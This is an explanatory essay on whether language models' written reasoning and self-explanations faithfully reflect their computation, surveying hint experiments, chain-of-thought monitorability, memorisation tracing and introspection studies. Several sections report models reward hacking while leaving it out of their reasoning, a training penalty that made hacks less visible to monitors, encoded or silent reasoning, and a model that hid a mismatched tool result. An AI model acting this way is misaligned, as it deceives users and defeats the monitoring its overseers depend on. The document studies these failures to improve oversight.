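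Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether a particular answer came from a general circuit or a memorised link, whether a model's conclusions still depend on how the premises are arranged when the words are new, and whether information from the prompt guides later steps. The claim that language models only associate is partly factual, and the rules researchers have found for handling arbitrary symbols count strongly against it, unless "association" means anything a network learns through training.

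Gottlieb and colleagues ask when inferences made by a model's components count as the model's own, which is partly a question of fact and partly one of definition. The human visual system works out an object's shape from ambiguous light, which involves a kind of inference, but nobody thinks a person makes an inference just by seeing. A model could likewise have components that make inferences without making any itself. In people, the difference is probably connected to which conclusions a person can report, question and take back. Researchers can test a model for those abilities, but they would still have to decide which ones are required.

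## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as arriving at a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other, and a chain of thought often reads like that. If the text accurately records how the model reached its answer, anyone can look for bad reasoning by reading it, but otherwise they have to look inside the model.

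### Three questions about the same text

Suppose a user asks whether 391 is a prime number and adds that they doubt it. The model writes that 391 is 17 × 23 and answers that it isn't prime. A reader can ask three separate questions about this text:

1. Are the steps valid? They are, because 17 × 23 = 391.
2. Does the answer depend on them? A researcher could delete the multiplication and ask for an immediate answer. If the model still answers that 391 isn't prime, it didn't need the multiplication.
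3. Do the steps describe the computation that produced the answer? If the model simply agreed with the user and then found an argument, they don't.

A valid argument can therefore be an unfaithful explanation, and a faithful explanation can contain a mistake. Suppose the user gives no opinion, and the model tries each possible factor, wrongly writes that dividing 391 by 17 leaves a remainder of 5, and concludes that 391 is prime. If correcting the remainder to 0 changes the answer, the answer depended on the mistake, and the text may be a faithful record of how the model went wrong.

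Researchers can check whether the written steps are valid, and they can change the steps to see whether the answer depends on them. Testing whether the steps show how the model reached its answer is harder, because researchers need information about the computation from a source other than the text.

### Adding a hint

One way researchers test this is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

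In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of difficult questions. In one version, the right answer to every example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

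In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which, unlike those models, had special training in writing out their reasoning. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. They also trained a model in six environments, each with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

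If a model changes its answer to match a hint but doesn't mention the hint, that is strong evidence that its written reasoning is unfaithful, except in the few cases where the answer would have changed by chance. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because the model can still misdescribe everything else it did. Most of these questions were also multiple-choice, so a model could reach the hinted answer without writing anything.

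### Removing, rewording and replacing the text

Other tests leave the question alone and change the chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened it, reworded it or replaced it with filler, and found that this changed the final answer in some cases but not in others. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use similar changes to distinguish three problems:

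- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model settles on an answer first and then writes an argument for it.
- In encoded reasoning, the words carry information that an ordinary reader can't see, for example through a code.
- In internalised reasoning, the model computes silently while it writes, so the content of the text doesn't matter.

Each problem should produce a different pattern when researchers change the text and measure how likely the model is to still give its original answer.

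| Type of reasoning | Text removed | Text reworded | Text replaced with irrelevant reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Less likely | About as likely | Less likely |
| Post-hoc | About as likely | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Encoded | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Internalised | Less likely | About as likely | About as likely |

In internalised reasoning, the model needs to write something, because every extra token gives it another run through its layers, but the text can be about anything. Pfau and colleagues had earlier shown that models can learn to reason this way while writing only dots.

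To measure how much the answer depends on having a text at all, Liu and colleagues use this score:

Necessity = (ln *p* − ln *q*) ÷ −(ln *p* + ln *q*)

Here *p* is the probability of the answer after the model's chain of thought, and *q* is its probability without one. The score is 0 if removing the chain of thought makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer becomes almost impossible. A fall from 90% to 10% gives 0.91. However, the scale exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 95% gives 0.67, even though the model would almost always give the same answer.

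Nobody knows for sure which ordinary models have these problems, so Liu and colleagues built models that have them. They trained copies of OLMo 3 7B Think on three puzzles, with 5,000 examples of each. One puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate. Another small model, Qwen3 4B, had scored at most 18% on these puzzles without a chain of thought and at least 92% with one.

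The post-hoc model received the answer in the prompt and learned to write a justification. The encoded model learned to write its steps with code words in place of numbers and key terms. The internalised model learned to write about a different puzzle, such as working out a date, and then give the right answer to the puzzle in the prompt.

As training went on, each test picked out the model it was meant for. On one puzzle, the sign of encoded reasoning faded later in training, so a single check at the end could have missed it. The post-hoc case was also rather easy, because the answer was still in the prompt after the researchers removed the reasoning, and the model only had to copy it. A model that had silently worked out the answer would be a more realistic test.

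These tests can't show that a text is faithful, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They measure whether the answer depends on the text, and an answer can depend on a text that leaves out something important. Removing the text can also disrupt a model that has rarely answered without one, which would make the text look more necessary than it is.

### Tracing single words to memorised patterns

Even when the answer depends on the written steps, the model may have produced some of them from memory. A familiar phrase can lead the model to write a wrong number in a calculation, and the later steps may follow correctly from that number. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such phrases in the output of OLMo 2 13B, whose training text is public and searchable.

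For each token, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and looked up how often each one appeared in the training text together with certain earlier words. They then compared the two rankings:

Memorisation score = ρ(probabilities of the 20 candidates, frequencies of the 20 candidates)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues calculated it in three ways. The local score uses the words immediately before the token, the mid-range score uses influential words from earlier in the model's answer, and the long-range score uses influential words from the question.

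In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. The right answer was six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the token "5" had a local score of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. This suggests that the model continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

The researchers tested four tasks in their usual form and in rarer forms that used larger numbers, base-2 arithmetic, longer lists or unusual instructions. They used one model to find the first wrong step in each failed answer and GPT-4o to identify the wrong tokens in that step. The table shows how often the local score was the highest of the three scores for those tokens.

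| Task | Usual form | Rarer forms |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 67% | 47% |
| Calculating a formula | 52% | 44% |
| Counting items in a list | 52% | 66% |
| Capitalising book titles | 65% | 65% |

The table compares sources of memorisation with each other. One of the three scores has to be the highest, even if all of them are low, so the table doesn't give the share of mistakes that memorisation caused. The paper's summary makes it easy to misread the result as showing that memorised phrases caused 44–67% of the mistakes.

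A better indication is that high scores help to locate mistakes, though the connection is fairly loose. In 57% of the wrong steps, at least one of the three highest-scoring tokens was wrong, whereas three tokens picked at random would have included a wrong one in 38%.

In the usual forms of the tasks, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, but in the rarer forms incorrect steps scored higher. Familiar patterns apparently help when they fit the problem and mislead the model otherwise. The method also can't distinguish recall from calculation when both favour the same token. For example, a model that really adds 2 and 2 will write "4", which is also the most common continuation.

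Writing out steps can make a model worse at a task it can do from memory. OLMo capitalised 87.5% of ordinary book titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it worked through the steps.

### Penalising what a model writes

If a developer penalises a model for writing a chain of thought that reveals cheating, the model could stop cheating or just stop mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's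 solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its hacks, but probably in far fewer words. Someone who searched the text for suspicious terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

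In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training may make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor even when the reasoning isn't penalised directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward, so pressure on the output can change the reasoning too. The paper also attributes the problem to rewards that don't match what the developer wants.

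Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. This is encouraging, but reasoning that helps a reader predict an answer may not show how the model reached it. For example, if a model settles on option A and then writes an argument for it, a reader can predict the answer from the argument even though the argument played no part in the choice.

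### When the model needs the text

A chain of thought can be useful without being completely faithful. Developers often have another model read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. The text's monitorability is how well such a monitor can predict a particular property of the original model's behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of monitoring a promising but imperfect safeguard and warn that it may be fragile.

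Emmons and colleagues (2025) defended the monitoring of written reasoning against the results from hint experiments. In those experiments, the models didn't need to write anything to reach the answer, so the text could be a rationalisation. If a problem takes more steps than a model can do silently, they argued, it has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. The experiments with made-up facts support this, since models that couldn't combine two facts silently did well once they wrote down the intermediate step.

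Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in the argument. A model may need written reasoning for one part of a problem while something else influences the answer without appearing in the text. In a medical diagnosis, for example, the model might need to write out several steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single step that it doesn't write down.

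To measure this, they compared how often a model gave the right diagnosis with and without a particular piece of information about the patient. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of correct answers with the information and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share without it. Then:

R = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ *p*<sub>1</sub>

R is the minimum share of correct answers that the information must have influenced. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't. R is then 10 ÷ 50 = 20%, so the chain of thought should mention the influence of sex in at least 20% of the correct answers. If it mentions this in only 2% of them, the monitorability score is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, where 1 is the maximum.

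Bürger and colleagues counted a chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. They couldn't have reached these answers before writing out their reasoning, so post-hoc rationalisation can't explain the omission.

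The method assumes that anything with a measurable effect is important enough to mention. One could object that sex is an ordinary part of a diagnosis, and that a doctor might also use it without mentioning it. The method also applies to a whole set of answers, so it can't identify which individual ones the information influenced. Still, someone checking a model for bias would want to find an unmentioned influence of a patient's sex.

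The defence is stronger for misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model needs many consecutive steps devoted mainly to what the monitor is meant to detect. They think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, where monitoring worked almost perfectly, were probably of this kind. A complicated plan to deceive someone would be easier to catch than a small bias, provided the model writes its steps in readable language. This condition matters because the encoded and internalised test models also needed their texts, but a reader would have learned little from them.

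### When models need less text

The defence also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that amount is increasing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one.

When models answered without written reasoning, those with lower perplexity after their initial training did better. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of initial training, so developers can hardly skip it to avoid this effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026)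 collects further evidence of this relationship and asks every leading developer to publish its figures.

Some changes in architecture also help models to reason silently. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, like the small one that learned to combine isolated facts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A design that helps a model combine facts more generally can therefore remove its need to write the steps down. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers had noticed Astra reasoning less in visible text.

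The evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over it, which should make it difficult for them to hide anything there. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. As Cheng points out, Gemini 3.1 Pro already had an unusual amount of it, but nobody knew because the test didn't exist when Google released the model.

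A model that can control its written reasoning may not use that ability to hide anything. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with six measures of monitorability in 12 models. The relationship varied with the measure and with how the models were asked to change their reasoning, so a model's control score is a poor substitute for testing whether a monitor can catch it.

As models get better at reasoning without writing, Emmons and colleagues' argument covers fewer problems, though this doesn't refute it. A new model may be able to solve a problem without writing out the steps even if its predecessor couldn't, and even if the two write similar text. Researchers therefore have to check which problems still require written steps by asking each new model to answer without them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked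 such changes in models before their release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's written reasoning.

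## Can a model accurately report the process behind its answer?

A chain of thought comes before the answer and may help to produce it, whereas an explanation given afterwards cannot have affected the answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59. Claude replied that it had added the units, carried the one and added the tens. Inside the model, however, the researchers had found one route that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

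Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition and to do addition in separate ways. Its training text contains many explanations of the school method, so it learned to write about carrying the one by predicting that text. No text describes how to add inside a transformer, so the model had to develop its own method. Training rewards the explanation for resembling what people write and the answer for being correct, but nothing in training checks whether the explanation matches the computation. If this is right, a model that had simply memorised the sum would probably give the same explanation.

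The question of how a model got its answer is also slightly ambiguous. A teacher who asks how a pupil got 95 may only want a reason to believe the answer, and carrying the one is a good reason. If a model gives the same explanation, it is wrong only if the question is about what happened inside the model.

Claude's descriptions of its calculations are sometimes accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic researchers found features for the step Claude described, taking the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. This is weaker evidence of a false report than the addition case, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed the calculation.

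### How people explain their own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make the same kind of mistake. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

In another study, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They tended to explain their choice by saying that Tide was well known or that their mother used it.

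Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their responses by judging what would be a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual cause. Their explanations are right when the real cause is also the obvious one. People can therefore describe their own thinking correctly without having observed it, and so can a model that has learned what explanations usually look like.

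### Injecting a concept

To find out whether a model can observe anything about its own activations, researchers need to know what is in them. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by putting a concept there. The paper sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report would change if the internal state were different. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so fails this condition.
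- **Internality:** the model doesn't work out its state by reading its own output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it, and isn't merely pushed into saying a word.

To represent bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered a question.

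Researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it kept writing about bread.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models in public use falsely reported one. The injected vectors didn't increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests they didn't make it more likely to say yes in general. To test whether the model said yes so that it could discuss the injected concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of the injections. Random vectors worked much less well,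 even at far greater strength.

Another experiment shows how a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its response. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before that response, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. Injecting the vector afterwards had no similar effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word, but the reason it gave was not based on them.

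### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3 235B detected 54% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, counting only coherent responses. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% of cases for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

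The models' wrong guesses suggest that they did not have partial access to the injected concept. With partial access, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its response, while its right ones came later, after about 43 words in one setting. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept less often if the injection was in later layers.

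Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The guess may be right because the injected vector makes the model more likely to say the correct word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people fill in a plausible explanation.

Their controls also raise doubts about the detection itself. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. Even in a setting without this problem, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and said yes in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than this, so some of the detection seems genuine, but the raw rates overstate it.

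*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the components that let Gemma 3 27B detect an injected concept. Some features in the layers after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later features that otherwise make the model say it detects nothing, much as features for known answers suppress Claude's default refusal. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting and guessing.

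The base version of Gemma, before its chat training, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Later training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads to refusals raised detection from 11% to 64% and false reports from zero to 7%. A model's denial that it can observe its own states is therefore poor evidence that it can't.

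The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that adding a document about introspection in language models to the prompt lowered Llama 70B's accuracy on a similar test from 75% to 38%, but raised Qwen 32B's.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that models can sometimes detect a disturbance in their activations, but that is very different from describing how they add. A model may detect an injected concept because it is foreign to the rest of the computation, whereas nothing about the model's usual method of addition would stand out.

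### Which information a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* investigated what makes a concept available for a model to report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to say "soccer", they replaced soccer with rugby in its activations, and it said it had been thinking of rugby.

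The researchers then split their representation of each concept into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens word directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variation. They scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
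| The J-space part of the representation | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The remainder had no effect when the J-space contents for the concept were held fixed. The J-lens finds directions that make a model say particular words, so the J-space was bound to have some advantage. But the model evidently has a lot of information about a concept that it can't use directly in a report.

A model can also use information in one task without having it available for others. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often whatever the task. The earlier swap from Spanish to French showed that the model used that representation to name a famous author but not to continue the passage. A concept's presence in the J-space therefore doesn't show that the current answer depends on it.

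In another experiment, the information reached the J-space only when the question required it. The model read a passage whose lines were all about the same length. Gurnee and colleagues gave it three tasks and, in each, replaced any J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
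| Continue the passage | None | Starts a new line in about the right place | No change |
| Say how long the lines are | Present | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Present at more positions | F (forty-six) | S (sixty-something) |

The results were similar across eleven passages. The model must track the line's length in some form to start a new line in the right place, but it does so outside the J-space. When asked for the length, the model also represents it as a number it can report or use in a further step.

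Gurnee and colleagues compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas can guess where an object is although they report not seeing it. The comparison is imperfect because the model can report the line length if asked, but asking changes what it computes. If it continues the passage and then says it counted 46 characters, the number may be right even though the model produced it only in response to the question.

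Something similar may explain Claude's mistaken account of addition. If its estimate and its last-digit calculation stay outside the J-space, they would be hard to report, and the school method would be the most familiar explanation. This is speculative because the two studies used different models. A researcher could test it by tracing the addition in a model with a J-lens and checking whether asking about the method brings either calculation into the J-space.

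### Naming a concept and describing a procedure

Even if a model could report everything in its J-space, it might not be able to say how it got from one item to the next. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A model that listed these numbers would be reporting its intermediate results correctly, but the list would be the same whether it reached 21 by carrying, by combining an estimate with a last digit, or by remembering the sum.

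Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had explained its answer by saying, "I worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled that the capital of Texas is Austin." This short explanation contains several claims about the model's process, and Lindsey and colleagues' experiments support some of them.

| What a reader might take the explanation to mean | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|
| The model represented Texas. | Texas features were active. |
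| The answer depended on Texas. | Replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento. |
| The model used no other route. | False. The Dallas features also promoted Austin directly. |
| The same steps would work for any state. | Unclear. The replacements were all real places whose capitals the model had learned. |

The explanation would be accurate but would leave out the shortcut. For most purposes that wouldn't matter, but it would to someone who wanted to know whether Claude could answer the same question about an invented city, because the shortcut wouldn't help there.

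### Translating activations into text

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can train another model to describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible:

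error = average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

Here **h** is the original activation and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. They report the share of the variation that the reconstruction captures:

share captured = 1 − error ÷ (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

The vector **h̄** is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the average squared distance from **h̄** is 10 and the error is 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activations but leave some out.

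In one of their cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool that runs code, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, so a user would naturally assume that 491 came from the tool.

The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that result. An attribution graph, like the one for the Dallas sentence, supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Claude noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

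The method can also reveal an influence that a model leaves out of its report. In one test, the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave an odd number much more often, and random changes had less effect. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

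### Mistakes in the descriptions

These descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often correct than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring words were more often correct than those that appeared once. Training improved the reconstructions but didn't reduce the rate of false statements.

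Researchers can check what a description says about the text by reading the text, but they can't check what it says about the model's thinking that way. The model that writes descriptions of activations could also infer things that an activation doesn't contain. If an activation contained only "36", "59" and "addition", the description might still mention carrying the one, because that is how people usually add.

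The initial training increases this risk. Before learning to reconstruct activations, the describing model was trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which were guesses at what a language model would be thinking while reading a text. It therefore started with plausible accounts of a model's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The method also describes only what an activation contains at one point, so it can't show the algorithm that connects one activation to the next. For 36 + 59, it might reveal an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5. To find out whether Claude combines them to get 95, researchers would still have to change each one and see what happens to the answer. The descriptions are most useful for suggesting what to test, as they were with the rigged tool.

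### General procedures with inaccurate reports

Whether a model uses a general procedure is a separate question from whether it describes its process accurately. The table gives four ways a model could answer 36 + 59 correctly. Only the Claude 3.5 Haiku case is real.

| | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
| **General procedure** | A model adds the digits, carries the one and says so. | Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate with a last digit and says that it carried the one. |
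| **Memorised association** | A model has stored "36 + 59 = 95" and says that it remembered the answer. | A model has stored "36 + 59 = 95" and says that it carried the one. |

Three of the four models give the same explanation, so a user can't tell from it which process produced the answer. Testing the models on new sums would show which have a general procedure and which have a stored answer, but it wouldn't distinguish the model that really carries digits from Claude, whose method also works on sums it hasn't seen.

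General procedures may often be easier to report than memorised answers when their intermediate steps pass through the J-space, as in two-hop questions. A lookup table has no meaningful intermediate steps to report. But the model can also start a new line at the right place in unfamiliar text, which takes a general procedure, without representing the line length in a form it can report. And "I remembered it" can be a completely accurate report of a memorised answer.

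A user who only wants the right sum can rely on a general procedure without knowing what it is. The model's account of that procedure matters when someone will act on it, for example to predict where the model will make mistakes. If Claude carries the one, its errors should often involve a missed carry. If it combines an estimate with a last digit, a bad estimate should produce an answer that ends in the right digit but is off by ten or more.

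### What would make a report trustworthy

The best evidence would be a report that changes when the process changes, even though the question and answer stay the same. A researcher could test this with an invented operation, because the model would have no human explanation to copy. Suppose "*a* blick *b*" means doubling *a* and adding *b*, so that 7 blick 4 is 18. She trains a model on many examples without describing the rule, and repeats 500 randomly chosen questions so often that the model memorises their answers. She then uses patching to confirm that it recalls those answers but calculates the answers to 500 new questions.

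Next, she asks after each answer whether the model remembered it or calculated it. A model that always says "calculated" would be right half the time. Because she chose the repeated questions at random and every answer follows the rule, a second model that sees only the questions and answers should also be right about half the time. If the tested model does much better, it must have information that the second model lacks. Lederman and Mahowald cite a similar comparison from 2025, in which Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on its outputs.

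A high score still wouldn't show that the model's reports depend on how it got its answers, because it might recognise a repeated question and output "remembered" without any information about the process. Du and colleagues' small networks still did much of the calculation for sums whose answers they had memorised, so recognising a question doesn't establish how the answer was produced. The researcher would therefore have to disable the stored answers while leaving the model's ability to recognise the questions intact. If the model then calculates the same answer, a report that depends on the process should change from "remembered" to "calculated".
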